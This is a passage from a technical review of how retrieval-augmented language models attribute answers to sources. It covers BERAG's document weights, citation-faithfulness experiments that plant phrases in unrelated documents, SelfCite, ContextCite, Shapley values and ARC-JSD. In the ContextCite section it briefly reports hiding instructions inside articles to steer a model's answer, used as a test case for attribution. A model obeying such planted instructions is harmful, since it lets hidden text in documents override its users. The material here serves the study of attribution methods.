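Chen and colleagues present the selection score as a result of the posterior, but one of their examples implies that they scored the prior. In that example, the dataset labels two slides as relevant. BERAG's prior is spread over both, and Chen and colleagues count this as successful evidence selection. By the end of the answer, the posterior has moved to only one of them, so selection based on the posterior would probably have failed. The 90.4% score therefore seems to measure how well BERAG recognises relevant slides before it answers.

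A system can select evidence well even if its selections have little to do with its answers. Tanaka and colleagues' model, M3D, writes the page numbers of the evidence separately from the answer, and its selections were right for 75.0% of the test questions. When they trained it without evidence selection, its share of correct answers on a separate development set fell only slightly, from 41.3% to 40.6%. Another of their programs, which selects slides but writes no answers, scored 69.8% on evidence selection.

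Tanaka and colleagues also report a joint score, which counts a question only if both the slides and the answer are right. M3D answered 33.5% of the test questions correctly but had a joint score of 28.0%, so about one in six of its correct answers came with the wrong slides. Chen and colleagues give no joint score for BERAG. Based on its separate scores for slides and answers, anywhere from none to 14% of its correct answers could have come with the wrong slides. A joint score would narrow that range, but it would still only compare the weights with human labels.

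### Why pruning changes so little

BERAG's pruning option, which drops low-weight documents after each token, is the closest thing in the paper to a removal experiment. In a test on 512 questions from Encyclopedic-VQA, pruning changed the score only from 70.3% to 70.7% with 50 documents, and about as little with 10 and 30. Simple arithmetic guarantees much of this result, so it is weak evidence that the weights correctly identify documents that don't matter.

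Let e be the total weight of the documents that the system drops. Let Q be the average prediction of the documents it keeps, with their weights rescaled to add up to one, and let R be the same for the dropped documents. The full ensemble's prediction is

P = (1 − e) · Q + e · R

and so P − Q = e · (R − Q). The usual way to measure how far apart two predictions are is total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any set of tokens. It can't exceed 1, so R and Q are at most 1 apart, and P and Q are at most e apart. With 50 documents, the rule keeps enough of them to hold more than 0.99 of the weight, which makes e less than 0.01. At any one step, pruning therefore can't change a token's probability by more than one percentage point.

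BERAG always writes the most probable token, so what matters is whether pruning changes which token that is. For the top token a and any other token b, the formula above gives

(1 − e) · [Q(a) − Q(b)] = [P(a) − P(b)] − e · [R(a) − R(b)]

The last bracket is at most 1, so b can overtake a only if a's lead was smaller than e. Pruning can therefore change the next token only if the two best candidates were within 0.01 of each other.

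This derivation doesn't depend on the weights being sensible. Even if they were assigned at random, dropping the documents with the last 1% of the weight would change the next token just as rarely.

The guarantee covers only one step at a time, so the effect of dropping documents over a whole answer has to be tested. A dropped document can't return, even if the later text would have favoured it. Suppose a document has a weight of 0.008 when the system drops it, and the next word is 50 times as likely with that document as with the others. In the full ensemble, its weight would have risen to 0.29. The stable scores suggest that such reversals rarely affect these answers, most of which are short.

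The speed measurements are more informative. In the same test, pruning cut the time per token from 470 to 44 milliseconds with 50 documents, and the pruned system took about the same time with 10 or 30. If 50 documents had equal weights, each would have 0.02 and the pruning rule couldn't drop any of them, so most of the weight must have settled on a few documents early in the answer. The arithmetic doesn't force the weights to concentrate, so this is an empirical finding about each document's share of the calculation.

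It still doesn't show whether the answers needed those few documents. Testing that would require dropping the documents with the highest weights instead. If the dropped weight is 0.9, the bound allows the prediction to change by up to 0.9, so an unchanged answer would be new information.

### Correct answers without the labelled document

As the section on REALM described, BERAG answered at least a tenth of the Encyclopedic-VQA questions correctly when its only document was not the labelled source. Such answers make up a larger share of the correct answers on InfoSeek. With one retrieved document, BERAG had the labelled source for 13.1% of the InfoSeek questions but answered 20.0% correctly. At least a third of its correct answers therefore came without the labelled source, and for each of these a different document had a weight of 1.

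These are minimums, because they assume that BERAG was right every time it had the labelled source. Mensink and colleagues directly measured accuracy with and without the labelled source for another system, in which Google's language model PaLM answered from a retrieved section of Wikipedia. Accuracy was 82.3% with the labelled section and 20.7% with a different one, close to the 19.7% PaLM achieved with no retrieval. If BERAG also answered 82.3% of questions correctly when it had the labelled source, its overall score of 50.4% would mean that it was right on about 30% of the other questions, and that over a third of its correct answers came without that source. This estimate is rough because the two systems use different models.

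Some of these answers may not have come from memory. Another page may state the same fact, and a model can sometimes guess from the picture. On Encyclopedic-VQA, a program judges whether an answer means the same as the reference answer, and it may occasionally accept a wrong answer. InfoSeek's exact-match scoring avoids that problem.

Results from other systems suggest that many correct answers on InfoSeek come from memory or guessing. *ReAG* (2025) reports that Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model from the same family as BERAG's, answers around 20% of the questions correctly with no documents, about the same as BERAG with one. *PreFLMR* (2024), which introduced BERAG's retriever, reports that adding retrieval to a question-answering system raised accuracy by about 9 points on InfoSeek, to 30.7%, and by about 34 points on Encyclopedic-VQA, to 54.5%. By that comparison, a model could give roughly two thirds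 as many correct answers on InfoSeek without retrieval as with it. A high document weight on InfoSeek is therefore a less reliable sign of where the answer came from than an equally high weight on Encyclopedic-VQA.

### The empty document as a warning

In one variant of BERAG, every list includes an empty document. If this document has the highest posterior, the system predicts that retrieval has failed, meaning that the labelled source is not in the list. On InfoSeek with one retrieved document, the prediction was right 93.2% of the time.

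That is less impressive than it sounds, because the retriever failed on 86.9% of the questions, so a program that always predicted failure would have been right just as often. Chen and colleagues also asked three other models directly whether the document was sufficient, and the best of them was right 77.3% of the time. The empty document becomes more useful as the list gets longer and always predicting failure becomes less accurate.

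| Retrieved documents | Always predicting failure | Highest posterior on the empty document | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86.9% | 93.2% | 6.3 points |
| 2 | 78.6% | 90.0% | 11.4 points |
| 3 | 71.8% | 86.8% | 15.0 points |
| 5 | 63.4% | 83.3% | 19.9 points |

The middle column of the table above differs from Chen and colleagues' because it uses the failure rates that match the number of documents. They list 63.4% for three documents and 51.0% for five, but according to their own figures for the retriever, these are the rates for five and ten. The variant's F1 score, which combines missed failures with false alarms, supports this correction. With five documents, the F1 score was 0.87 and the accuracy was 83.3%, which together imply that the variant correctly flagged at least 53% of all the questions as failures. It couldn't have done so if only 51.0% were failures.

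Under Chen and colleagues' stricter scoring rule, ordinary BERAG no longer beats a program that always refuses to answer once the program's scores are corrected. The rule rewards refusing when the labelled source is missing and answering correctly when it is present. In their figures, ordinary BERAG leads with three documents (68.0% to 63.4%) and with five (57.8% to 51.0%), but the program's corrected scores are 71.8% and 63.4%. Ordinary BERAG also loses with one document and with two. The variant trained with the empty document still beats the program in every case, scoring 78.1% with three documents and 72.0% with five.

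The sample size is in some doubt. Chen and colleagues say the prediction test used 256 questions, but a score of 93.2% isn't possible with that many, since 238 correct predictions make 93.0% and 239 make 93.4%. If the sample was that small, its failure rate could easily differ from 86.9% by two points, which would matter most for the narrow margin with one document.

Even with the longer lists, the test measures relevance. The empty document tends to get the most weight when the labelled source is missing, which is also what the variant's training encouraged. The variant may have learned to indicate that the source is missing, but not that the model is answering from memory.

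The result also doesn't show that the posterior predicted failure better than the prior. Ordinary BERAG predicted failure from the scores behind its priors and was right 89.4% of the time with one document. The variant was trained differently and used a different rule, so either difference could explain its higher accuracy. Chen and colleagues could have separated the two by reporting how well the empty document's prior predicted failure in the variant.

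The empty document's weight has a more definite meaning as a share of the calculation. The run with the empty document uses only the question and the picture, so a weight of 0.7 means that at least 70% of the answer's probability came without help from any retrieved document. The real figure may be higher, because the runs with documents can also use the model's memory. A high weight on the empty document is therefore a useful warning, but the answer may still have come from memory when the weight is low.

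### What the slide heat maps show

Chen and colleagues show heat maps of the weights for six SlideVQA questions. They say BERAG focuses on a slide when the posterior is concentrated on it, which accurately describes the ensemble's calculation. But they also use the maps to explain how the system reached its answers, and a concentrated posterior is not enough to show that.

The weights change most clearly on a question about what comes after "SUM" in a figure, which BERAG correctly answered "SIGMOID". The prior was uncertain, and the weight settled on the correct slide only towards the end of the answer, so that slide must have made the later tokens more likely than the other slides did. If its weight rose from 0.40 to 0.95, for example, the leave-one-out formula implies that the answer would have been 12 times less probable without it. Some of the rise could be due to the capital letters,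 since the model might have guessed the right word with a different slide but favored writing it as "sigmoid". Even so, readers should look for this kind of change in a heat map.

For the question about sponsors, where Chen and colleagues attributed the wrong answer to miscounted logos, the prior already put most of the weight on the correct slide, and the posterior barely changed it. If that slide had a weight of 0.98, the pruning bound implies that the ensemble's prediction was within 0.02 of what that slide's run would have predicted by itself. The error must then have occurred in that run, and not because the other slides outweighed the correct one.

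The weight can't show what went wrong in that run. The model may have miscounted, failed to recognise some of the logos, or given a plausible number without counting anything, and all of these would produce nearly the same heat map. With a prior of 0.98, the slide's weight would have fallen below one half only if the answer had been more than 49 times as likely with the other slides. A reader also couldn't easily tell from the colour whether the weight had stayed at 0.98, meaning the answer was equally likely with the other slides, or risen to 0.998, meaning it was about ten times as likely with this one. Adding or removing logos and asking again would be a much better test of whether the model counted them.

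The diagnosis of another wrong answer is more convincing. The question asks which company ranks first in spending on an activity, and the posterior is concentrated on a slide that numbers the companies on the left and gives their scores on the right. Chen and colleagues suggest that the model mistook the numbering for the ranking. This fits the slide's layout and would explain why the system chose the wrong company. But most of the evidence comes from the layout and the wrong answer, while the posterior identifies which slide to inspect.

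The questions with two labelled slides are more revealing, because no run has both slides. One question asks for the death rate per 100,000 from "brain attack". One slide contains the number, and the other explains that a brain attack is a cerebrovascular accident, or stroke. BERAG correctly answered 60.2. The weights were uncertain at first and then shifted towards the slide with the number.

Chen and colleagues take BERAG's high score on SlideVQA as evidence that it can combine information from several slides, but the brain attack example doesn't support that. BERAG's runs can share information only through the text of the answer, which here is a single number. The run with the right number must therefore have found it without the other slide's explanation, perhaps because the model already knew that a brain attack is a stroke.

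Tanaka and colleagues built these questions in a way that makes such shortcuts possible. Their workers took a question about one slide and replaced a name in it with a description based on another slide. In one example, "North" became "the region with 70% of journals". A model would usually need the second slide to work out which region that is, but it may not need one to identify a common medical term. The questions are labeled as having two relevant slides because workers used two slides to write them, so a particular model may not need both to answer.

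The leave-one-out formula implies that removing the explanatory slide would have made "60.2" more probable if the slide's weight ended below its prior, as the shift towards the other slide suggests. A selection score based on the labels counts this slide as a correct choice, even though it was probably lowering the probability of the correct answer.

The heat maps also don't show how weight is distributed among the unlabelled slides. Each labelled slide has its own row, but all the others share one row called "Other Documents". If that row has 40% of the weight, a reader can't tell whether one wrong slide has almost all of it, which would suggest a specific mistake, or many slides share it, which would suggest general uncertainty. A user of a real system would have no labels, so the maps would need a row for every slide.

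### The missing tests of faithfulness

Chen and colleagues did not test whether a document's posterior predicts its effect on the answer. They didn't rerun BERAG after removing the highest-weighted document or changing a fact in it. They also didn't ask the same questions without any retrieved documents, which would have shown how many the fine-tuned model could answer from memory.

The paper also does not directly compare the posterior with the prior as explanations. This matters because the prior already ranks the labelled document first for most of the Encyclopedic-VQA questions. If the posterior predicted the effects of removing documents no better than the prior, updating the weights during the answer would add little to the explanation, even if it improved the answers.

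## Citations the model writes: the Command R+ experiment

Many systems name their sources without computing document weights. They concatenate the retrieved documents and instruct the model to write citations in its answer, usually a document's number after each statement. The model predicts these numbers like any other token. The weights in a document ensemble help choose the next word, but a written citation comes after the statement, so the model could have written a different citation without changing the statement.

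Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2025), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions*, the published version of their 2024 preprint, call a citation faithful if it meets three conditions:

- The document is one of those that the system retrieved.
- The document supports the claim.
- The document had a causal effect on the claim.

A model may attach a citation to only part of a claim. For example, it might cite a document for just the words "Carl Weathers" when the claim is that Carl Weathers played Apollo Creed in *Rocky*. A document that merely contains his name doesn't support that claim.

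The experiment's definition of faithfulness requires a cited document both to support the claim and to influence the answer. A citation to a document that the model misread is therefore unfaithful, however strongly the document influenced the answer. So is a citation to a page that says only that Bonn is no longer the capital of Germany, even if it helped the model arrive at "Berlin". Jacovi and Goldberg, by contrast, wanted a faithful explanation of a wrong answer to identify whatever caused the error. Requiring both support and influence makes sense for citations, since readers use them to check a claim as well as to learn where it came from. But a document weight can accurately measure influence even when the document doesn't support the claim, so the two are better tested separately.

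The Berlin example shows why post-rationalization is hard to detect. A model that recalls the answer and then looks for a document that agrees may write the same text and citation as a model that takes the answer from the document naming the capital. A reader can see that something is wrong only if the model cites the nightlife guide, because the word "Berlin" appears there.

Reading can't distinguish identical outputs, so a test has to change the input. Wallat and colleagues derive two requirements from their definition. First, if someone alters the relevant information in a cited document, the model should change its statement or reach it in another way. Second, if someone adds irrelevant documents, the citations should stay the same as long as the answer does. They tested the second requirement.

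### Planting a phrase in another document

The experiment used Command R+, a model with 104 billion parameters that Cohere trained to answer with citations. For each of 1,444 questions from Natural Questions, the model received five Wikipedia passages of about 100 tokens each. Cohere's procedure has the model pick out the relevant passages, choose which to cite, write an answer without citations, and then rewrite it with them. On average, the model cited about three passages per statement.

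Wallat and colleagues then took a phrase that carried a citation, typically about four tokens long, appended it to a different document and ran the model again. When asked about Apollo Creed, Command R+ had answered "Carl Weathers" and cited two passages. The researchers added "Carl Weathers" to the end of an article about Richard Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address. The model gave the same answer but now cited the Nixon article as well as the original two passages.

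The experiment did this with random documents, documents the model had judged relevant but not cited, and documents it had cited for something else. The percentages cover only cases where the original phrase reappeared in the new answer.

| Document that received the phrase | Cases | Phrase reappeared | Model cited the altered document for it | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 1,344 | 936 | 116 | 12% |
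| Relevant but uncited | 702 | 476 | 273 | 57% |
| Cited for something else | 829 | 525 | 290 | 55% |

If the cases without the phrase count as ones where the planting failed, the rates are 9%, 39% and 35%.

### From these rates to post-rationalization

The experiment is good evidence that a few matching words can lead the model to cite a document. The speech doesn't mention *Rocky*, so citing it is a mistake however the model found the answer. But the conclusion in the paper's abstract, that up to 57% of citations lack faithfulness, doesn't follow. The 57% is the share of planted phrases that led to a citation under the most favourable conditions, not the share of ordinary citations that are unfaithful. In the Apollo Creed case, the two original citations may have been faithful.

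The experiment also doesn't establish that the answers came from memory, which is part of what post-rationalization means. A follow-up check gives some reason to doubt that they did. For the cases where Command R+ had cited an altered document, Wallat and colleagues gave it that document alone, and it produced the original phrase again only 14% to 21% of the time. When given the documents it had originally cited, it produced the phrase 30% to 41% of the time. If the model had recalled all these answers from training, the choice of documents should have made little difference. At least some of the answers probably depended on the original documents, and the model then added an unnecessary citation. The check is hard to interpret, though, because the model usually didn't repeat the phrase even with the original documents, and a model trained to answer from documents may not use what it learned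 in training.

Wallat and colleagues acknowledge a more basic problem with their test, which assumes that the insertion doesn't change how the model produces its answer. In the second run, "Carl Weathers" appears in one more place, and the model may draw on that added mention. The new citation would then be accurate for the second run but reveal little about the citations in the first.

Another weakness is that the experiment has no comparison run with nothing planted. Models that choose tokens partly at random may change their citations between runs anyway. In *CITECHOICE* (Selvam and Ghosh, 2026), 15% of GPT-5.4's decisions about whether to cite a document changed when it answered again from identical inputs. The missing comparison matters more for the relevant documents than for the random ones, which a model is unlikely to cite by chance.

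Khan and Bhuyan, who moved the citation for Heath Ledger's role as the Joker, added this comparison. Their model, Qwen2.5-7B, always chose the most probable token, so without the planted words it would reproduce its original answer and citations exactly. When they swapped in a random passage without planted words, their models cited it in 17 of 7,625 cases, so the planted words caused nearly all of the effect. For passages that the model had already cited for another sentence, counting any citation of the passage gave rates of 79% to 90% with planting. Those high rates are not evidence that planting attracted citations, because Khan and Bhuyan had chosen the passages for being cited and the rate without planting was 100%.

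On Natural Questions, Khan and Bhuyan found a rate of 11% for random passages, close to Command R+'s 12%. For uncited passages from the original list, they found only 14%, compared with 57% for Command R+. The two experiments differ in their models, selection of cases and citation rules. Qwen had to give exactly one citation per sentence, so it could cite the altered passage only in place of the original, while Command R+ could cite both. Command R+ also identifies relevant documents before it answers, and this step may have screened out many of the random ones.

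Khan and Bhuyan also raise a rival interpretation, that the model may have cited the altered passage because it was following the prompt. The prompt told it to answer only from the passages, and the altered passage did contain the planted words. This is quite plausible in the Joker case, where the altered passage was about an episode called *Christmas with the Joker* and now ended with "Heath Ledger plays the", which comes close to stating the claim. It is much less plausible for Nixon's speech. Khan and Bhuyan had not checked by hand how often this interpretation applies.

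### The same insertion in a document ensemble

Suppose a document ensemble receives the question about Apollo Creed, an article about *Rocky* and the article about Nixon's speech. The table uses invented numbers to show how planting "Carl Weathers" in the speech article could affect the ensemble.

| Case | Priors (*Rocky*, speech) | Probability of the answer given each | Ensemble's probability | Posterior of the speech article |
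|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before planting | 0.7, 0.3 | 0.90, 0.20 | 0.69 | 0.09 |
| The phrase raises the likelihood | 0.7, 0.3 | 0.90, 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.28 |
| The phrase raises only the prior | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.90, 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.18 |
| Model knows the answer, before planting | 0.7, 0.3 | 0.95, 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.30 |
| Model knows the answer, after planting | 0.7, 0.3 | 0.95, 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.31 |

If the phrase makes the name more likely in the speech article's run, that article's weight rises from 0.09 to 0.28. The phrase also raises the ensemble's probability for the answer from 0.69 to 0.87, so the larger weight reflects a real change in the calculation. Command R+ could cite the speech article even if it had contributed nothing, which can't happen in an ensemble because a document's weight is its share of the answer's probability.

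But the speech article still doesn't support the claim, and seeing it with 28% of the weight could mislead a user just as the false citation could. BERAG computes its priors from a model that has read each document, so a planted name might raise the speech article's prior without making the answer more probable in that article's run. In the example, the article's weight doubles while the answer's probability falls from 0.69 to 0.55.

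The weights also can't show whether the answer came from memory. If the model can already name the actor who played Apollo Creed, inserting his name barely changes the weights, so the ensemble would easily pass the insertion test. Stable weights under insertion are therefore poor evidence of faithfulness unless the test also measures what the model can answer without documents.

### How well newer models' citations reflect use

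Wallat and colleagues did not alter the relevant information in cited documents, because they thought interpreting the result would require a better understanding of the model's internals. Abbas and colleagues did a version of this in the value-replacement test described in the opening section. Their highest rate, 15.7%, is well below Command R+'s 57%, partly because it measures how often the model ignored the passages when answering rather than how often it cited a passage that didn't support the claim.

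Their first attempt gave higher rates, 12% to 22%, because they replaced the values in the passage text but not in the titles. A model could read the original year in a title and appear to remember it. Fixing this lowered the rate for Qwen2.5-7B from 18.7% to 8.2%.

The same study provides the best evidence against assuming that a model answered from memory just because it could have. Without any passages, Qwen2.5-7B could produce the original value for 220 of the claims, but it followed the altered passage in 191 of those cases. So even a model that can name the capital of Germany from memory may well take it from the document. The test can't show which source the model uses when the document and its memory agree, as they usually do.

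*Did the Model Use That?* (2026) tests more directly whether a model can report that a passage influenced its answer. It determined influence by comparing the model's answers with and without the passage. On FaithEval, a set of multiple-choice questions with passages, the model credited the passage in 98% of the cases where it had influenced the answer, but also in 65% of those where it hadn't. Training on such comparisons lowered the first rate to between 86% and 92% and the second to between 21% and 38%, so the model gave many fewer false credits but missed more real influence. A second set of questions had only five to eight influential cases, too few to tell whether the improvement carries over.

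Training for correct answers doesn't seem to have the same benefit. Khan and Bhuyan tested three search agents that other researchers had built from Qwen2.5-7B by rewarding correct final answers. The agents followed planted phrases about as often as the original model. The only clear difference was that one agent did three percentage points worse on web pages. The experiment would probably have detected a change of seven points or more, so a small improvement remains possible. The agents also had to answer from five supplied passages, although they had learned to search for themselves.

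Abbas and colleagues studied open models with at most 14 billion parameters, and Khan and Bhuyan studied open models with at most 7 billion, so their rates may not hold for the largest models. Size does seem to matter, since the share of claims from memory in the Qwen family rose from 1.2% in the smallest model to 13.3% in the largest.

Selvam and Ghosh studied a much stronger model, GPT-5.4, but measured which sources it cites rather than which it uses. They recorded its web searches and found 113 pairs of documents where both documents supported the same fact. They rewrote one document in each pair in two ways, as plain prose and with headings and lists, without changing the facts, and had the model write its final answer again with each version. The structured version received 0.5 more citations per answer (95% confidence interval 0.2 to 0.84), while the total number of citations didn't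 rise. So how often a source is cited is a poor guide to how much it contributed factually. However, the layout may also have changed which document the model drew on, in which case the extra citations could still be faithful.

van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked for the cause inside Llama-3.1-8B. They gave it a question such as "What is the capital of Uganda?" with either a relevant or an irrelevant document, then copied internal signals from one run into the other to find out which ones controlled whether it wrote a citation. Much depended on whether the document and the question mentioned the same thing, here Uganda. The signals at the answer itself were not among the most decisive. Strengthening the relevant components by a fifth restored over 90% of missing citations with a negligible effect on the accuracy of the answers.

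This is strong evidence that a model's citations can fail to reflect how it produced its answer. Van Dort and Heuss suggest that citing and answering may run in parallel, but they didn't trace how the model produced its answers, so they can't tell how much the two processes overlap. Their main analysis also covered only one model reading one short document at a time.

### SelfCite: training citations by removing the cited text

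If a model's citations don't reliably reflect use, developers can try to train them to. Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, reward a citation according to what happens when they remove the cited sentences from the input, and when they keep only those sentences. Let r be a statement, C all the text the model received, and E the cited sentences. The two scores are

drop = log P(r | C) − log P(r | C without E)

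hold = log P(r | E) − log P(r | C)

The drop is the leave-one-out effect, applied to all the cited sentences together. The hold is high if those sentences alone keep the statement probable. When the two are added, log P(r | C) cancels, which leaves

reward = log P(r | E) − log P(r | C without E)

The system samples ten citations for each statement and keeps the one with the highest reward, leaving the statement unchanged. Chuang and colleagues also used 2,000 examples to train the model to prefer these improved citations to its original ones. On LongBench-Cite, a long-document test, a combined score for citation precision and completeness rose from 73.8 to 77.5 with selection alone, 77.9 with training alone and 79.1 with both.

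Wallat and colleagues regard citations that a system adds in a separate step after writing the answer as unfaithful by design. SelfCite suggests that this is too strong. Its selection step also picks the citation after the model writes the statement, but by measuring how the cited text affects the same model's probability of making that statement. A later search for a passage that merely agrees with the statement does not measure this.

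However, the reward does not discourage every wrong citation. If the model gives "Berlin" a probability of 0.97 with any of the documents or none, the reward is about zero whether it cites the encyclopedia entry, the nightlife guide or nothing. Training then gives the model no reason to leave out a citation for something it remembered. Copies of a fact also cause problems, as they do for leave-one-out effects. If a statement has a probability of 0.9 with either of two copies and 0.04 with neither, the reward is zero for citing one copy and log(0.9 / 0.04), or about 3.1, for citing both. The reward is therefore higher for citing every copy, even if the model used only one.

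The published scores can't show how much these problems matter. Another model, GPT-4o, judged whether the cited sentences supported the statements, so the test measured correctness, whereas the reward measures an effect on the model. Abbas and colleagues applied the drop and hold scores to the claims from their own test. In pairs of one claim from memory and one from the passages, the drop score ranked the two correctly 59% of the time on average and the hold score 67%, compared with 50% for guessing.

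## Removing documents to see what changes: ContextCite, Shapley values and ARC-JSD

A model that reads all its documents together has no document weights, and the citations it writes may not reflect what it used. But anyone who can see its token probabilities can delete part of the input and measure how much less probable the original answer becomes. SelfCite uses such deletions to choose citations. Other methods use them to score every document or sentence, and differ mainly in which deletions they make and how they measure the change.

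### ContextCite: learning from random deletions

Deleting one document at a time, as leave-one-out does, misses facts that appear twice. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, delete many parts of the input at once. Their method has four steps:

1. Split the documents into sentences.
2. Delete a random half of the sentences, on average, and record the probability that the model still gives to its original response.
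3. Repeat this with new random deletions, at least 32 times in their experiments.
4. Fit a simple model that predicts the probability from which sentences were present.

The simple model has one weight per sentence, and that weight is the sentence's score. If vᵢ is 1 when sentence i is present and 0 when it is missing, the prediction for the probability p is

log[p / (1 − p)] ≈ b + w₁v₁ + … + w_d v_d

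The left side can take any value, whereas a straight-line fit to p itself could predict probabilities below 0 or above 1. The fitting procedure, LASSO, penalises large weights, so most of them are exactly zero. This suits the problem because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences. In an example about the weather in Antarctica, two of the 98 input sentences accounted for most of the response, and 32 runs were enough to find them. Each run contains information about every sentence, so the number of runs needed grows mainly with the number of sentences that matter and only slowly with the total.

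Cohen-Wang and colleagues evaluate the scores in two ways. For the top-k log-probability drop, they remove the k highest-scoring sentences and measure how far the log-probability of the response falls. A bigger fall means the method found sentences that mattered more. For the linear datamodeling score, they test how well the scores predict the effects of new random deletions. They add up the scores of the sentences that remain after each deletion, then check whether these sums put the deletions in the same order as the response's actual probabilities.

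Neither test uses human labels, and the second is close to the prediction criterion for faithfulness from the opening section. The tests aren't specific to ContextCite, so researchers could apply both to a document posterior.

On questions about Wikipedia articles, questions that combine several documents, and news summaries, ContextCite with 32 runs matched or beat leave-one-out and several other methods. It could at best match leave-one-out at finding the single most important sentence, since leave-one-out measures that directly. These results show that the scores predict the effects of deletions well, but they can't show that deletion is the right way to find an answer's source, because the method and its tests both rely on deletion.

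A test with a known cause is more independent. Cohen-Wang and colleagues hid instructions in articles, such as an order to begin the answer with a certain phrase, and checked whether ContextCite could find the sentence responsible. ContextCite ranked that sentence first more than 95% of the time. However, some test sets had only about 20 examples each, and a hidden instruction changes a response far more than an ordinary fact does.

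ContextCite can also score a single statement, using the probability of that statement given the response so far. This score can miss a source that the statement relies on indirectly. If a response reads "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old", deleting the sentence with the birth year from the context barely changes the probability of the age, because "1990" is already in the response. BERAG's weights would not change at "34" for the same reason, but they would keep any change that occurred at "1990".

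### Shapley values for documents

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a group's winnings among its members. Nematov, Kalai and colleagues (2025), in *Source Attribution in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, apply them to retrieved documents. Let v(S) be the log-probability of the original response when the model reads only the set of documents S. With n documents in total, the Shapley value of document j is

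φⱼ = Σ_S [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] · [v(S with j) − v(S)]

where the sum covers every set S that leaves out j, including the empty set, and |S| is the number of documents in S. In words: add the documents one at a time, note how much the log-probability rises when j arrives, and average this over all possible orders.

Suppose a model reads the museum's notice, a copy of it, and the guidebook. It gives "five o'clock" a probability of 0.15 with no documents, 0.2 with only the guidebook, and 0.9 whenever it has the notice or the copy. The table lists how much each document adds to the log-probability for each order of adding them.

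| Order of arrival | Notice | Copy | Guidebook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice, copy, guidebook | 1.79 | 0 | 0 |
| Notice, guidebook, copy | 1.79 | 0 | 0 |
| Copy, notice, guidebook | 0 | 1.79 | 0 |
| Copy, guidebook, notice | 0 | 1.79 | 0 |
| Guidebook, notice, copy | 1.50 | 0 | 0.29 |
| Guidebook, copy, notice | 0 | 1.50 | 0.29 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.10 |

Removing any single document leaves the answer's probability at 0.9, so every leave-one-out effect is zero. The Shapley values correctly show that the notice and its copy mattered. Their sum, 1.79, is the logarithm of 0.9 / 0.15 and measures how much the whole list helped. If the model had already given the answer a probability of 0.9 without documents, all three Shapley values would be zero, whereas posterior weights would still add up to one.

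Computing exact Shapley values requires running the model on every possible set of documents, which means 1,024 runs for ten documents. Nematov and colleagues did this for 100 questions from Natural Questions and 100 from BioASQ, a biomedical dataset, and compared the results with methods that need fewer runs. Kernel SHAP tracked the exact values best. It fits a linear model as ContextCite does, but gives more weight to runs where almost all or almost none of the documents are present. ContextCite did almost as well, and leave-one-out did much worse.

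They also removed every set of two to five documents to find the set whose removal lowered the response's probability most. The table shows what share of that set's documents each method ranked at the top, for Mistral 7B on Natural Questions. The last row gives the share expected from guessing.

| Method | Model runs | Two documents | Five documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact Shapley values | 1,024 | 80% | 78% |
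| Kernel SHAP | 100 | 79% | 76% |
| ContextCite | 100 | 80% | 77% |
| ContextCite | 32 | 73% | 68% |
| Leave-one-out | 11 | 57% | 61% |
| Guessing | 0 | 20% | 50% |

For five documents, leave-one-out was only a little better than guessing. The exact Shapley values still missed about a fifth, although their 1,024 runs include every possible removal. They missed these because they reduce the results to one number per document, which can't show that two documents matter only together or can replace each other.

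To study such cases, Nematov and colleagues wrote questions about fictional places, so the model couldn't already know the answers. When two documents stated the same fact, every method gave a higher score to whichever came first in the input. The researchers call this a position bias, but their example suggests that the scores may have been right. The documents describe a greeting in different words, and the model's answer followed the wording of the first one. When the order changed, so did the wording of the answer. Removing the first document would have made the model's exact sentence less likely, even though the second document still stated the fact.

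Other questions were written to require two documents, one identifying an actor as the most popular on her planet and one giving her salary. All the methods scored the salary document higher, and Nematov and colleagues conclude that they undervalue the other one. But if neither document had helped without the other, their exact Shapley values would have been equal. The unequal values show that the salary document made the answer more likely even when the other was missing. It names the actor, calls her one of the highest earners and supplies most of the answer's words, so the model may have been able to guess the answer from it alone, as BERAG may have done with "brain attack".

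### ARC-JSD: comparing all the next-token probabilities

Leave-one-out and ContextCite look only at the probability of the words that the model wrote. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Attributing Response to Context*, compare the probabilities of all possible next tokens. Their method, ARC-JSD, deletes one sentence at a time, keeps the response fixed, and adds up the differences over its tokens:

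score(cᵢ) = Σⱼ JSD(pⱼ, qⱼ)

Here pⱼ is the model's distribution over the next token at position j given the full input, and qⱼ is the distribution with sentence cᵢ removed. The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) is the average of the Kullback–Leibler divergences of pⱼ and qⱼ from m, the mean of the two distributions. It is zero when the distributions are identical and at most one bit.

This can detect changes that leave-one-out misses. Suppose the model writes "1867", having given it and "1871" a probability of 0.5 each, and deleting a sentence moves all of the probability on "1871" to "1876". The leave-one-out effect is zero because the probability of "1867" hasn't changed, but the Jensen-Shannon divergence is half a bit. The sentence influenced the model's predictions without affecting the probability of the answer it wrote.

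However, the divergence doesn't show whether a sentence made the answer more or less likely. If there are only two possible tokens, a sentence that raises the answer's probability from 0.6 to 0.9 gets the same score as one that lowers it from 0.9 to 0.6. The posterior has the same limitation.

Li and colleagues tested four models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters on three sets of questions, and report that ARC-JSD was about 10.7% more accurate on average than earlier methods. They measured accuracy by how often the top-scoring sentence was the one the dataset labels as the source. As with BERAG's scores for selecting slides, this measure tests relevance.

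ARC-JSD needs one run per sentence, so the computation it requires depends heavily on the input's length. Inputs average 94 sentences in MuSiQue, a set of questions that combine several documents, compared with five in the shortest dataset. Li and colleagues report speed-ups of up to three times over earlier methods, but their formula for ContextCite's computation ignores the input's length. By that formula, ContextCite with 256 runs takes about 7.5 times as much computation as ARC-JSD on a typical MuSiQue input. But ContextCite deletes half the sentences in each run, and counting only the sentences the model processes reduces the ratio to about 1.4. By the same count, ARC-JSD takes nearly six times as much computation as ContextCite with 32 runs.

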